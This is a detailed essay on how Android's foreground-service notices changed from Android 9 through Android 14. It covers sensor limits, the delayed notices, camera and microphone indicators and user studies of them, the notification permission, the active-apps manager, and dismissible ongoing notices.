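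This seems a sensible compromise, because the runner has to see the notice once before she can refuse it, which gives her a chance to learn what she is refusing. Seeing it once doesn't help if she forgets about it six months later.

By now Android was enforcing the minimum level that Smyth set out in a December 2018 post on the Android Developers Blog. Briar's developers opened their entry in response to that post, wanting to know whether their low setting affected how Android treated the service. Their question suggests that some developers who had minimised their notices were unsure of the rules.

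### How people handle notifications

The complaints came from people annoyed enough to write, and the articles from journalists who follow Android closely. Studies of notifications in general better show how ordinary users behave, although they mostly cover messages and alerts.

The largest studies recorded what happened on people's own phones. Pielot, Vradi and Park (2018), in *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications*, analysed 794,525 notifications from 278 users, who received a median of 56 a day. They examined how people handled five categories of notification, with individual and group messages counted separately. *Continual Prediction of Notification Attendance with Classical and Deep Network Approaches* (2017) used 446,268 notifications from 279 users to predict whether someone would open an app shortly after it posted a notification.

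Counts of opened apps and dismissed notifications are good ways to study messages, but they are poor measures of a service notice. A runner who glances at the drawer, sees that the tracker is recording and puts the phone away has used the notice as Google intended, but a study that counts opened apps can't distinguish her from someone who ignored it. A low dismissal rate would not show that people wanted to keep an ongoing notification either, because in 2017 and 2018 Android normally stopped them from swiping it away.

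Ongoing notifications are also hard to count. A run tracker that refreshes the distance every ten seconds updates its notification 360 times an hour. A median of 56 notifications a day is hard to reconcile with counting every such update, so studies of this kind have to exclude ongoing notifications, count each one once, or treat them separately. Any of these choices can be reasonable for research on interruptions, since a silent update interrupts nobody, but the resulting headline figures can't be used to measure service notices.

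How often people change their settings at all is a better guide to whether they switch notices off. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of the research, describes a study in which only a few people tended to change notification settings for individual apps. If this holds for service notices, most people who disliked them would have left them on, and very few would have taken the eight-step route in Android 8.1. People in the same study wanted finer control over how and when notifications reached them, so leaving the settings alone did not mean they were content.

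People's plans may give a different impression from their habits. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), 30 people turned off notifications on all their devices for a day. They felt less distracted and more productive. Afterwards, about a third said they intended to disable some sources of notifications, and about half intended to use Do Not Disturb or similar settings more. But they said this at the end of an unusual day, when they were thinking about everything that interrupted them. A silent service notice is much less annoying, and they might not have bothered to disable one.

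*Intelligent Notification Systems* helps explain the complaints. It reports that people accept disruptive notifications only when they contain useful information, and that people get annoyed with apps that keep sending irrelevant ones and may consider deleting those apps. Someone who has turned on a VPN learns nothing new from a notice that it is running. The finding about annoyance also gives some support to the developer who believed that a permanent notification was making people uninstall his app, although it is more about repeated alerts than a single permanent notice.

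In smaller studies, researchers asked people for their reasons. *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (Pielot, Church and de Oliveira, 2014) followed 15 people for a week, combining a log on the phone with an online diary. *An Experience Sampling Study to Evaluate Why Users Dismiss Smartphone Notifications* (Neff and Wintersberger, 2022) had 17 people give a reason every time they swiped a notification away. Many of the dismissed notifications were still valuable to them, so a removal is not always a rejection. Someone may simply have read the notice and then cleared it. Clearing a service notice, however, also removes any Stop button while the work continues.

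Özdemir, Mottus and Lamas (2025), in *Echoes of the Day*, used diaries to study how people's days affect their experience of notifications. They grouped the influences into those from the notification, the day and the user. A runner may well welcome the tracker's notice during a race and resent the same notice at work. A diary can record such a difference, but only if people notice the notification, and a silent one at the bottom of the drawer is easy to miss.

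### Was the notice worth the annoyance?

Some users disliked the system notice enough to install an app or search through the settings to remove it, but the evidence does not show what share of users did so. Google could presumably have counted how many phones had the switch turned off, but it does not seem to have published a figure. The research on settings suggests a small minority, although the press coverage could easily give the impression that removing the notice was widespread.

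Google had a reasonable case for the notice. Android Authority's *How Oreo is better than Nougat* (2017) said that background tasks can be insidious because the user doesn't know how much they drain the battery. How-To Geek said that a badly behaved app could keep the phone from going to sleep, and that earlier versions of Android gave people no real way of knowing. That was an exaggeration, since the Running Services screen had existed since 2009, but people had to suspect a problem before they would look there. How-To Geek also told readers that hiding the notice would not stop an app from draining the battery, and that they would have to change the app's settings or uninstall it.

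Most of the critics accepted this in principle, but they reasonably objected to constant notices about apps they had chosen to run. The notice was useful only to someone who did not already know the app was running. Android could not distinguish a VPN that its owner wanted on all day from a tracker that its owner had forgotten to stop, so it showed the same message for both as long as the service ran. A user who turned the notice off because of her VPN would also miss it on the day she forgot to stop the tracker.

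## 2018 to 2021: sensor access, delayed notices and indicators drawn by the system

### Android 9 limits access to sensors

Google had mostly defended the service notice as a way to save memory and battery. With Android 9, released in August 2018, it also began using the notice to help protect privacy. An app in the background could no longer use the camera or microphone, or receive readings from sensors such as the accelerometer, which detects movement. Google applied these limits to every app on a phone running Android 9, whatever version the app targeted, and told developers who still needed sensor readings to use a foreground service.

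According to Android Authority, an idle app that tried to record sound would get empty audio, and Android would disconnect it from the camera. An app could avoid this only by staying on screen or by running a foreground service, which showed an icon in the notification area. If the run tracker used an ordinary service to count steps with the accelerometer, the count would stop while the phone was in the runner's pocket. With a foreground service, the app would keep counting, and she would see a notice that it was running.

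An app showing a service notice could now be listening to the user, but she would learn this only if the developer said so in the notice. Google seems to have seen the problem. Android Police's *In Android P, notifications for apps running in the background...* (2018) reported that a test version of Android 9 added a camera or microphone icon to the notification of a background app using either one. Android supplied the icon, so the user did not have to rely on the developer's description.

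The icon still depended on the notice, so it would presumably disappear if the runner switched off the notice's channel. Google's rule tied sensor access to a foreground service but did not require the service's notice to be visible to the user.

### A permission that users never see

Android 9 also introduced a permission called FOREGROUND_SERVICE. An app that targets Android 9 or later has to request it to create a foreground service; otherwise, Android reports a security error. The user has no chance to refuse, because Google's *Behavior changes* classes it as a "normal" permission, which Android grants automatically. When the runner first uses the tracker, Android shows her a prompt about location access but none about running a foreground service.

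Users therefore learned nothing from the permission. But apps declare it in their manifest, the file that lists the permissions they request, and that declaration could help Google or an outside researcher find apps that use foreground services.

Apps use service types, which are labels, to tell Android what a foreground service does. Google added a location type in Android 10 and camera and microphone types in Android 11. An app that targets Android 11 has to declare the camera or microphone type if its foreground service uses either one. Apps that target Android 14 must declare a type for every foreground service. Each type now has its own permission, so a service that uses the camera needs FOREGROUND_SERVICE_CAMERA as well as the general permission.

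A developer makes these declarations to Android, and they do not change what the user reads. The run tracker could correctly declare a location service and still post a notice containing only the word "Running".

### The app still writes the notice

Shepherd, Kalbantner and colleagues (2021) found two weaknesses in how the Android 9 rules protected users. Their paper, *A Side-channel Analysis of Sensor Multiplexing for Covert Channels and Application Fingerprinting*, is mainly about how apps could misuse motion sensors, a problem they reported to Google in June 2021. First, Android granted the permission automatically, so an app could read the motion sensors in the background without the user's approval. Second, the notice was then the user's only warning, and the app could choose its heading, text and icon with few restrictions.

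Apps with nothing to hide also use this freedom. Pushy is a company that delivers push messages for other developers' apps. Its help page *How can I enable foreground service functionality on Android* describes the notice as "fully customizable" and mentions that developers can show their users how to hide it. Pushy uses the foreground service to keep messages arriving, and the notice is just a side effect.

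MITRE ATT&CK's *Foreground Persistence* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on computers and phones, reports that hostile apps have also used notices that told users nothing useful. It advises users to uninstall any app whose persistent notification they do not recognise. This sensible advice helps only users who see the notice and find it odd.

Shepherd and colleagues suggested that each service notice should list the sensors the app is using. They expected technical names to confuse people and thought broader terms such as "motion" or "position" might work better, but wanted user testing first. "Position" would help someone who had forgotten that the run tracker was on. "Motion" might be less useful. The researchers detected sensor use in 57 of the 250 most popular Android apps, and 53 of those, mostly games, used the accelerometer. They tested apps on screen, so the figures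 don't show how often "motion" would appear in a service notice, but an app's use of the accelerometer clearly gives little reason for suspicion.

### Android 12 delays the notice

While the notice was taking on this new role, Google was also trying to show fewer of them. Tate, in *Defer FGS notification display for a few seconds*, changed the code for Android 12 so that many service notices would appear only after ten seconds. (FGS stands for foreground service.) The stated reason was to disturb users less when a service runs only briefly. In Tate's version, the delay works like this:

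1. The service calls startForeground() and supplies its notice as before. Android protects the service immediately.
2. Android checks whether this notice is one that should appear at once. If so, it posts the notice.
3. If not, Android sets a timer for ten seconds. If the same app already has another notice waiting, the new one takes the earlier deadline.
4. When the time is up, Android checks whether the service is still in the foreground. If it is, the notice appears. If the work is over, the user never sees a notice.

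An app can't restart the clock by taking a service out of the foreground and putting it back, because Android keeps the original deadline.

Tate exempted some notices from the ten-second delay: those for calls, navigation and media playback, and those for services that record the phone's screen, show it elsewhere or communicate with a connected device such as a watch. Apps targeting older versions of Android kept the immediate notice, and developers of newer apps could ask for one. Any notice with a button also appeared at once. A run tracker's notice would appear as soon as the runner tapped Start if it had a Finish button, and ten seconds later if it had no button. The exemption for buttons makes sense because a user may want to stop a task in its first few seconds.

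The delay makes no real difference to a run that lasts an hour. But if an app takes six seconds to upload a photo, its service now gets full protection and the user sees no notification. For short tasks, Google had given up the notification it promised with startForeground(). How many services finish within ten seconds is unclear, but Google probably wouldn't have added the delay if there were only a few.

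CommonsWare had argued in 2013 that such brief notices disappear before they can annoy anyone, but Google evidently came to disagree. A notice that lasts three seconds may be more distracting than one that stays, and by the time the user opens the notification drawer to read it, the work has already ended and can't be stopped.

Some developers wanted the immediate notice back. In *Make download notification appear immediately*, a proposed change to a shared code library on GitHub, a developer argued that the ten-second wait could confuse people who had just started a download. Someone who taps Download and sees nothing happen may well tap it again. The download notice was useful feedback on something the user had asked for.

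### Android 12 blocks most starts from the background

Google paired the delay with a much stricter rule about when a foreground service may start, having taken a first step in Android 11. According to Google's *Foreground services in Android 11*, a foreground service that an app starts from the background can't use the camera or microphone, and it can use location only if the user has granted the app background location access.

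Android 12 went further and, with a few exceptions, stopped apps that target it from starting foreground services while in the background. The runner can still start a run, because the tracker is on screen when she taps the button. But if a shopping app she last opened on Tuesday tries to start a foreground service from the background on Thursday night, Android will normally block it.

Before this rule, the shopping app could have started its service and posted a notice, and the runner would have had to find the notice, understand it and decide what to do. The ban protects her without any action on her part, even if she has switched off every notification on her phone. For services that users never asked for, this is surely better protection than any wording Google could have required in a notice.

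Apps do have legitimate reasons to start work from the background, so Android allows exceptions, some of which Google has since narrowed. One exception is for apps with permission to draw over other apps. Those that target Android 15 must now also have a visible window when they start the work, unless another exception covers them. Android 15 also stopped apps that target it from launching certain types of foreground service when the phone starts up.

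The ban does not cover work that the user started and then forgot. If the runner drives home with the tracker still on, Android does not block the service, because she started it with a tap. She still depends on a notice to learn that it is running.

### The camera and microphone indicators

Android 12 stopped relying on the app's notice to disclose camera and microphone use. When an app uses either one, Android displays an icon at the top of the screen. Gadget Hacks' *Your Android Phone May Be Spying on You* describes a green bubble that shrinks to a green dot after about a second, and reports that every manufacturer using Android 12 has to include the indicator. The user can tap it to see which app is responsible.

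The app neither writes nor posts this indicator. The Android Open Source Project's technical documentation, *Privacy indicators*, explains that an app has to go through Android to reach the microphone, and that Android records each use. The part of the system that draws the status bar monitors those records and shows the icon when a non-system app starts using the microphone. The icon stays for at least five seconds, even if the use is very brief. A user who opens the details also sees any app that stopped using the camera or microphone within the previous 15 seconds. A foreground service that records for eight seconds might finish without showing its notice, but the microphone indicator would still appear.

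The documentation mentions no user setting that hides the indicator. It does mention a configuration switch, which Google needed because it delivered the feature and turned it on in separate steps. Users can instead switch off the microphone or camera itself, which stops ordinary apps from receiving sound or pictures, so the icon does not appear. This is a better choice than the one users had with service notices, because when the runner switches off the tracker's notice, the tracker keeps recording and she can no longer see that it is running.

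Perhaps Google could leave out an off switch because the green dot takes up almost no space, unlike the system notice in Android 8, and because most apps use the camera or microphone for only a few minutes at a time.

The run tracker mostly uses location, which got a system indicator much later than the camera and microphone did. Android Authority's *Android 16 QPR3 finally lets you see exactly which app is tracking* (2025) reported that a test version of an Android 16 update had added a location icon that users could tap to see the apps involved. Google had tried this in Android 13 but never released it. In March, 9to5Google (2026) described the Android 17 version, a persistent blue dot that appears whenever a non-system app uses location. Google said it aimed to bring location up to the standard it had set for the camera and microphone, and that users could change an app's permission from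 the same place.

### Do people notice the indicator?

Experiments since Google announced the Android 12 indicators suggest that the icons are harder to spot than The Record, a computer security news site, thought at the time. The site called them "very easy-to-spot" and considered them clearer than the orange dot on iPhones.

In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023) tested 122 Android users and later excluded two. Participants used a web browser on their own phones to open a simulated phone with imitations of four well-known apps. Two tasks, taking a photo in WhatsApp and making a voice call in Messenger, made obvious use of the camera or microphone. In the other two the use was hidden, with the simulated phone turning on the camera while participants posted a tweet and the microphone while they looked for a song on Spotify.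 Each person saw the indicator in two of the four tasks. After each task, the researchers asked whether the app had used the camera or microphone, and if so, when.

They then ran a similar test with 38 people to compare Android's indicator with a pop-up they had designed. The pop-up named the app, showed a red icon and made red bands pulse at the sides of the screen. It disappeared after five seconds. The table gives the number of correct answers in both tests, adding the camera and microphone tasks together:

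| Use of camera or microphone | First test: no indicator | First test: Android's indicator | Second test: Android's indicator | Second test: pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 93 of 120 (77.5%) | 100 of 120 (83.3%) | 28 of 38 (74%) | 36 of 38 (95%) |
| Hidden | 0 of 120 (0%) | 6 of 120 (5%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |

Without an indicator, the number of people who noticed hidden use was bound to be zero, because there was nothing to notice and the researchers excluded the two people who claimed to have noticed something. With the indicator, 114 of 120 people still missed the hidden use. In tasks where the camera use was obvious, the indicator made a small difference that could easily be chance, and most people could tell from the app itself that the camera was on.

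Distraction can't be the whole explanation, although people concentrating on a task may not see a small change at the edge of the screen. The researchers showed the 114 people screenshots of the task they had just done, one of them with the indicator visible, and asked again. Only ten, under 9%, corrected their answer, though Guerra and colleagues treated this as a substantial improvement. Some people may have seen the dot without connecting it to the camera or microphone, although the researchers had explained it at the start. Others may have just confirmed their earlier answer to finish faster.

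The study's design could have made participants either more or less likely to notice the indicator. They had just learned about it, and after the first task they knew what the researchers would ask, so they should have been more alert than usual. But nobody was really filming them, so they had little reason to care. About 65% were between 18 and 24, and most did not yet have Android 12 on their own phones. Of the 33 who did, 4 noticed the hidden use, which is hardly better than the overall rate.

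*Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android*, a later experiment by Guerra, Milanese and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of 29 university students instead of relying on their answers. The students alternated between quizzes and games, and an indicator appeared for eight seconds during each. They looked at or near Android's indicator for an average of 966 milliseconds in the quizzes and zero in the games. For a pulsing disk, the average was 2,114 milliseconds in the quizzes but only about 225 in the games. The researchers counted any gaze within 250 pixels of the indicator and discarded 40 of their 174 observations, so the exact times are rough, but this casts little doubt on the zero result.

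A follow-up paper, *Seeing is Believing* (Guerra, Milanese and colleagues, 2026), tested the disk on 14 people who were watching videos or using apps, and again found that it had a limited effect. Participants looked mostly at text and moving objects near the middle of the screen. The researchers then designed a pop-up with text at the top centre, which attracted more attention.

These results make a strong case that a larger sign with words works better than a dot, at least the first few times. None of the experiments shows what would happen after a month. A pop-up with pulsing red bands on every call would probably become unbearable, and the reaction to Android 8's much quieter notice suggests that many people would try to turn it off.

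A dot that few people notice can still discourage misuse by a popular app. If an app with a million users secretly turned on the microphone and 5% of them noticed the dot, 50,000 people would know, and any one of them could expose the app by posting a screenshot. The developers who fixed their apps in 2013, after Android 4.3 exposed them, seem to have responded to this kind of embarrassment. The dot offers much less protection to someone whose phone has a spying app that hardly anyone else uses.

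## 2022: notices can be swiped away and an active-apps manager appears

Android 13, which Google released in August 2022, let users swipe away service notices. It also required apps to get permission before any of their notifications, including service notices, could appear in the drawer. To make up for this, Android began to show its own list of the apps running foreground services, with a button to stop most of them. Google calls this active-apps manager the Task Manager.

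### Swiping the notice away

From Android 13, users can dismiss a foreground service's notice by default, according to Android Developers' *Foreground services*. The service keeps running after the user swipes the notice away. The change applied to every app on a phone running the new version, so developers could not delay it by targeting an older one.

Suppose the tracker's notice gets in the runner's way while she is reading her messages. Before Android 13, she would have had to find the notice's channel and switch it off, which would also have hidden the notice on every later run. Now she can swipe it away for this run only, which suits a passing annoyance better but is also much easier to do without thinking. Many of the notifications people swiped away in Neff and Wintersberger's study were still valuable to them, and someone clearing a crowded drawer could easily remove this one with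 the rest.

Developers could still prevent users from swiping a notice away. *Why did Android 13 remove the foreground service notification*, a programmers' discussion from June 2022, quotes Google's advice to mark the notification as ongoing by calling setOngoing(). On Android 13, a conscientious developer could therefore keep the tracker's notice in the drawer for the whole run, but a developer who preferred that users forget about the service could leave the default in place.

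### Apps must ask before they notify

Until Android 13, an app could send notifications as soon as the user had installed it, and she had to switch off the ones she didn't want. The Android Open Source Project describes the new arrangement as opt-in, and gives fewer interruptions and less information overload as the reasons for it. Android Developers' *Notification runtime permission* explains how it works:

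- A newly installed app can't send notifications until the user allows it.
- If the app targets Android 13 or later, the developer decides when to ask her. If it targets an older version, Android asks, usually when the app starts up.
- If she taps "Don't allow", Android blocks nearly all of the app's notification channels. If she swipes the question away without answering, nothing changes, so a new app stays silent.
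- When she upgrades an older phone to Android 13, the apps already on it can go on sending notifications, unless she had switched them off.

The last of these is often temporary. Under the Android Open Source Project's instructions to phone makers, an upgraded app that targets Android 13 loses its temporary permission when the user first opens it, unless the user had already changed its notification settings. The app then has to ask for permission like any other. Media playback notifications need no permission, and neither do call notifications from apps that manage their own phone calls.

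An app can still run a foreground service if the user refuses the permission. Google told developers that users who refuse no longer see the app's service notices in the drawer but still see the app in the active-apps manager.

The permission prompt covers all of an app's notifications. A runner who taps "Don't allow" because she expects nagging messages about weekly goals also loses the notice that the tracker is recording her location. Notification channels let her keep one and refuse the other, but only if she first allows everything and then switches off the goals channel in the settings. Few people are likely to do this for a notice they have never seen.

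The permission also gave developers a new way to run a service without a notice. The Android Open Source Project's instructions let the developer of a newly installed app that targets Android 13 decide "when and if" the app asks for the permission. If the app never asks, its notifications stay blocked. An upgraded app without the permission must ask before it can run any more foreground services, but the instructions set no such condition for new installations.

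Traccar's *No notification on Android 13*, a thread on the forum of a company that makes location-tracking software, seems to show this happening by accident. A user called Maciej could not see the tracking app's notice on Android 13 and could not turn notifications on, because Android had disabled the switch. Anton Tananaev, one of Traccar's developers, replied that this was expected and that, as far as he could tell, the service didn't need the permission. He added that on his own Google Pixel, a bubble at the bottom of the notification drawer showed that one app was active.

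A disabled switch is consistent with an app that had never requested the permission. If so, the app was tracking the phone's location with no notice in the notification drawer, although neither the developer nor the user had tried to hide it. Developers had to supply an invalid notification to get the same result in 2012, but by 2022 they could get it by not requesting the permission. The active-apps manager was then the only part of the system that still listed the service.

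### Google's reason for the manager

Google presented the manager as a remedy for a side effect of the new permission. The Android Open Source Project's *Task Manager* explains that users who turn off an app's notifications also stop seeing the required ones, which report what the app's foreground services are doing and which resources they are using. The manager was meant to show that information elsewhere. Google placed it "in a subtle way" so that it would not interfere with important notifications.

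That phrase suggests that Google no longer counted the service notice among the important ones, which is understandable after the complaints about Android 8. But the notice is easy to miss, because only someone who has already opened the drawer can see it. In the experiments by Guerra and colleagues, most people overlooked an indicator even when it was at the top of a screen they were looking at.

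Google had tried a design that kept more of the original notice. In a prototype found in the e Foundation's copy of Android's code, a service notice that the user dismissed moved to a new section at the bottom of the drawer, and tapping it there brought it back. The code calls this section a dungeon, as Google's engineers had jokingly called the list of apps in Android 8. The manager in Android 13 doesn't keep the distance or any Finish button from the tracker's notice, but with the prototype the runner could have swiped the notice away and later recovered it with both.

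### Opening the list

Dobie, in *How to stop foreground services from the notification drawer in Android 13*, described the steps on a test version of the system:

1. Swipe down from the top of the screen to open the notification drawer.
2. Swipe down again to open the full panel of quick settings.
3. Find the active-apps control at the bottom left, beside the settings and power buttons. If no app is active in the background, the control is missing.
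4. Tap it to open a list headed "Active apps".
5. Tap Stop next to an app.

Each row shows the app's name and, according to xda-developers-usa (2022), how long it has been active. The control at the foot of the drawer shows a count, such as "2 active apps". In the e Foundation's copy of the code, this is a count of apps, so an app with three foreground services adds only one. Android can also put a dot on the control when something has changed since the user last closed the list. In Kozynski's *Put security footers in new footer* (2022), the count shrinks to a bare number when the same strip also has to show a security message.

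If the runner has an always-on VPN, the drawer shows "1 active app" all day, and the count rises to 2 when she starts the tracker. If she swipes away the tracker's notice, then forgets to tap Finish and drives home, the only sign in the drawer that the tracker is still running is a count of 2 instead of the usual 1.

The list is more reliable than the notices because Android compiles it. An app appears there whatever Android version it targets and whether or not it has posted a usable notification, and the only text the developer controls is the app's name. But the list is less informative than a good notice because it doesn't show what a service is doing, although Android has had a label for location services since Android 10. In the e Foundation's copy of the code, the manager displays a message that running in this way improves the apps' "functionality, but it may also affect battery life".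 Treating background work as a battery issue is reasonable for a music player, but it leaves out what someone might most want to know about a location tracker, which is that it is using their location.

### What the Stop button stops

A tap on Stop does more than end the foreground service. Android Developers' *Handle user-initiated stopping of apps running foreground services* lists the effects:

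| What ends | What survives |
|---|---|
| The whole app, which Android removes from memory | Scheduled jobs, which still run at their set times |
| Any music or other media the app is playing | Alarms, which still go off |
| The service notice | The app's place in the history of recent apps |
| The record of which screens the user had open in the app | |

The Running Services screen stopped only the service, but the new button works more like the task killers Google criticised in 2010. Google does not explain the change, but if the button had ended only the service, the rest of the app might have been able to restart it.

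Android Developers' *Foreground Services (FGS) Task Manager* says that Android sends the app no message when the user taps Stop. The app can find out only when it next starts, by looking up why it last ended. In May 2022, lovestudycom, a developer who blogs in Korean, tried this and found that the restarted app could read that it had stopped at the user's request, along with the date and time.

Stop is therefore a poor substitute for Finish. When the runner taps Finish, the tracker can save the run before it ends the service, but Stop can interrupt the tracker at any point. A tracker that writes each location reading to storage as it arrives will lose very little, but one that saves only at the end will lose the whole run. Google gave developers a command that imitates the Stop button so that they could test for this.

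The Stop button still gives her more control, especially when the tracker's developer has put no button in the notice. Swiping the app away from the list of recent apps generally doesn't stop its background work, as Dobie pointed out. From Android 13, she has a Stop button in the same place for almost every app she installs.

A stopped app can run again later because its jobs and alarms remain scheduled. When it does, it normally can't start a new foreground service, because Android 12 introduced a rule against starting one from the background. The older "Force stop" button in each app's settings also cancels the jobs and alarms.

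Google later made an exception for one kind of job, which the user starts and which must have a notification. These jobs also appear in the manager while they run. According to a comment in the e Foundation's copy of the code, an app cannot reschedule such a job after the user stops it from the manager. The comment advises developers to put their own button in the notification, so that the job can stop gracefully and the app can schedule it again. Developers therefore have a practical reason to provide a good way to cancel, because users who can't find one will stop the job from the manager.

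### Apps that users cannot see or cannot stop

According to Google's list, which lovestudycom copied in 2022, the manager leaves out system-level apps, safety apps that hold Android's emergency role, and any app on a phone in demo mode, the setting for display models in shops. The code in Severson's *Update task manager ui information on dialog opening* hides only system apps and apps on phones in demo mode, so the manager may have shown safety apps, at least for a time.

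Other apps appear in the list without a Stop button. The Android Open Source Project forbids phone makers from showing the button for apps central to the phone's functions, such as Dialer and Camera. Severson's code also hides it for system modules, which are components of Android itself. In *Hide the stop button for the device admin app*, Ji also hid it for apps with administrative control over the phone, which an employer might install on a work phone.

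These choices follow partly from a decision to reuse an existing list. Android already exempted some apps from its limits on background battery use, and Ji's *Expose the bg restriction exemption list as an internal API* made that list available to the manager. The list doesn't always suit this second purpose, because a user might exempt a messaging app from battery limits so that messages arrive on time and still want to stop it one evening. Ji's *Show the stop button in the task manager* therefore showed the button for apps that users had exempted themselves.

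Google kept adjusting the list after the release. In October 2022, *Create foreground service related exemption app-ops* (Ewansiha-Vlachavas, 2022) added a way to hide the Stop button for particular apps. A later change, *Apps can opt in to be stoppable in the task manager* (Park), lets phone makers name the system apps that are safe to stop. Park explained that Google had kept users from stopping system apps because doing so could be risky, but that this also kept them from stopping the harmless ones. Users can still stop a system app only if the manufacturer allows it.

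### The prompt after 20 hours

Android can also prompt the user to open the manager by posting a notification when an app has run a foreground service for at least 20 hours within a 24-hour period. Ji's *Monitor long-running foreground services* introduced this notification with the text "[app name] is running in the background for a long time. Tap to review." Tapping it opens the manager.

The Android Open Source Project's *App background behavior trackers* says that the prompt appears when a service has been running for a long time but the user can't see it, for instance because they have dismissed its notice. Ji's *Suppress the prompt for the apps with high bg battery usage* makes Android check, once the service has run for the set time, whether its notice is still showing. If it is, Android doesn't post the prompt. In the test that came with the change, a service with a visible notice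 produced no prompt until the test imitated a user dismissing the notice.

Take a messaging app that keeps a connection open all day and has a notice without buttons. It targets a recent version of Android, so its notice is subject to the ten-second delay:

| Time | What happens | What the drawer shows |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | The service starts and Android protects it | The count of active apps |
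| 08:00:10 | The notice appears | The notice and the count |
| 08:05 | The user swipes the notice away | The count |
| 04:00 the next day | The service has run for 20 hours | The count and, at the earliest, the prompt |

For 19 hours and 55 minutes, the count and the list behind it are the only signs that the service is running. The 20 hours begin when the service starts, regardless of when the user swipes the notice away. If the user had swiped it away at six the next morning, the service would already have passed the limit, and the prompt could have appeared soon afterward.

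In practice the prompt may come later than 04:00. Under the Android Open Source Project's *Add exemption cases for app background restrictions*, Android doesn't count time that the app spends on screen, so half an hour of reading messages would move the earliest time to 04:30. Android also adds up the separate periods when the service runs, so a three-hour break alone would move it to 07:00. A service that runs for 19 hours and then stops for five every day will never cause a prompt.

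Android originally waited a day after the first prompt before posting another, but Ji's *Extend the min interval of alerting long-running FGS per package* lengthened the interval to 30 days for each app. A service that ran all year with its notice hidden would cause about a dozen prompts. This is a sensible answer to the 2017 complaints about permanent messages for apps people had chosen to run. Someone who wants the messaging app on all day has to dismiss one notification a month, and someone who had forgotten about it gets a reminder, although a day is a long time if the app is doing something she would have objected to.

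The prompt is least reliable for the run tracker. *Add exemption cases for app background restrictions* exempts some apps, including those that work with a companion device such as a watch. It describes services that play media or use location, and apps with permission to read location in the background, as exempt or subject to a higher threshold. A tracker that the runner forgot to stop might therefore record her location for well over 20 hours without triggering a prompt. Google probably wanted to avoid prompting people who use such apps all day on purpose, but the runner would have good reason to ask about a hidden service that follows her movements.

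Google planned a second alert, for apps that used a lot of battery in the background. Li, in *Android 13 will warn you about apps with ‘excessive background battery usage’*, called it more targeted than the old "using battery" notice, which had never measured battery use. The new alert would appear only if the heavy use continued after the user dismissed the service notice or the service finished. According to Android Police's *Android 13 will alert you when an app is draining your phones*, it would not cover VPN apps or companion device apps, two groups whose users had complained about the notice in Android 8. Many users may never have seen the second alert, because according to the Android Open Source Project's page on the two trackers, the battery tracker is off by default, while the one behind the 20-hour prompt is on.

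### What is known about its use

Google's documentation for the manager gives no figures for how many people open it or tap Stop. Developers could collect partial figures for their own apps, since an app can read afterwards that its user stopped it. These figures would miss everyone who stopped an app and never opened it again, and those are the people most likely to have found something they didn't want. Developers would also need to separate Stop from other ways a user can end an app.

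In *Why did Android 13 remove the foreground service notification*, one programmer welcomed the change because icons would no longer fill the notification area. But the active-apps manager, like the Running Services screen before it, mostly helps people who already suspect something. How much was lost depends on how many people were still reading the notices.

The Stop button may also have given developers an incentive to write clearer notices, because users have less reason to stop an app when they understand why it is running.

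Users' experience also depends on who made the phone, because Google lets manufacturers modify the manager, including its appearance. In the Traccar discussion, Maciej replied to Tananaev's picture of the bubble that this might work on Google's version of Android but definitely did not on MIUI, Xiaomi's version. He may have overlooked the bubble or looked in the wrong place. But if Xiaomi had moved or removed it, someone using that phone could have had a location service running with no notice and no obvious list showing it.

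## 2023 to 2025: dismissible notices, time limits and Live Updates

### Android 14 makes ongoing notices dismissible

On Android 13, users could swipe away service notices by default, but a developer could still keep one in place by marking it as ongoing. Android 14, whose release *Android 14 is live in AOSP* (Burke, 2023) announced on 4 October 2023, let users dismiss ongoing notices too. Google applied the change to every app on a phone running Android 14, whatever version the app targeted.

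The user still can't swipe such a notice away while the phone is locked, and the "Clear all" button leaves it in the drawer, which Google says helps with accidental dismissals. A runner who taps "Clear all" therefore keeps the tracker's notice if the developer marked it as ongoing, but she can still dismiss it by accident when she means to swipe away the notification above it.

Kurucz, in *Dismiss Ongoing Notifications*, wrote the code for this. Before Android draws the list of notifications, it checks whether the phone is locked and works out which ones the user may remove:

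| Notice | Swipe on an unlocked phone | Swipe on a locked phone |
|---|---|---|
| Not marked as ongoing | Removes it | Removes it |
| Marked as ongoing | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Marked as ongoing, and of an exempt kind | Leaves it | Leaves it |

The exempt notices are those for calls and media playback, and those from the software that companies use to manage employees' phones and from a system component called the default search selector. For calls, Android originally exempted only notices that it could match to a phone call. In July 2023, *Relax policy for non-dismissible calls* (Reynolds, 2023) extended the exemption to any notice that uses Android's call layout and that the app marks as ongoing. An app could perhaps disguise another kind of notice as a call, but it would look odd.

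Google doesn't explain the exemptions. Notices for calls and music have controls that people need in a hurry, such as the buttons for hanging up or pausing, so dismissing one by accident would be a nuisance. With company software, the employer presumably wants the notice to stay. Location tracking isn't exempt, so the runner can swipe away the tracker's notice but not the one for her music.

### People who wanted notices to stay

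In 2017 users had complained about notices they couldn't remove, but after Android 14 some complained that they could no longer keep the ones they wanted. *How to bring back permanent notifications on Android 14 and 15* (2025), a guide by one such user, describes permanent notifications as sometimes annoying but useful for antivirus programs, downloads, and notes and reminders that the user wanted to keep in view. A careless swipe can now remove a reminder before the user has acted on it.

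In *Ongoing notification not working on Android 14* (2024), a user of Automate, an app for building automatic routines, found that a notification they had set as ongoing and not cancellable could still be swiped away. The user considered having the routine show it again after each dismissal. Henrik Lindqvist, Automate's developer, replied that it was probably best to "honor the users' wishes" and not show it again. That is good advice for someone who writes apps for other people, but this user had created the notification for their own phone and wanted it to stay.

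Android has a hidden setting that can restore the old behaviour for a single app. *Restore Persistent Notifications* explains how to turn it on by connecting the phone to a computer and typing a command, which the user may have to repeat after reinstalling the app. Google had therefore built a way for people to choose which notices should be permanent, but left it out of the ordinary settings. The number of people who have used the command is unknown, and a typical user is unlikely to try it.

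These complaints are weak evidence about the service notice as a safeguard, because they concern notifications people created themselves, such as shopping lists, which they don't need protection from. They do suggest that people object less to a notification being permanent than to having it imposed on them, so someone might keep a reminder on screen for a week but resent a VPN's notice within an hour.

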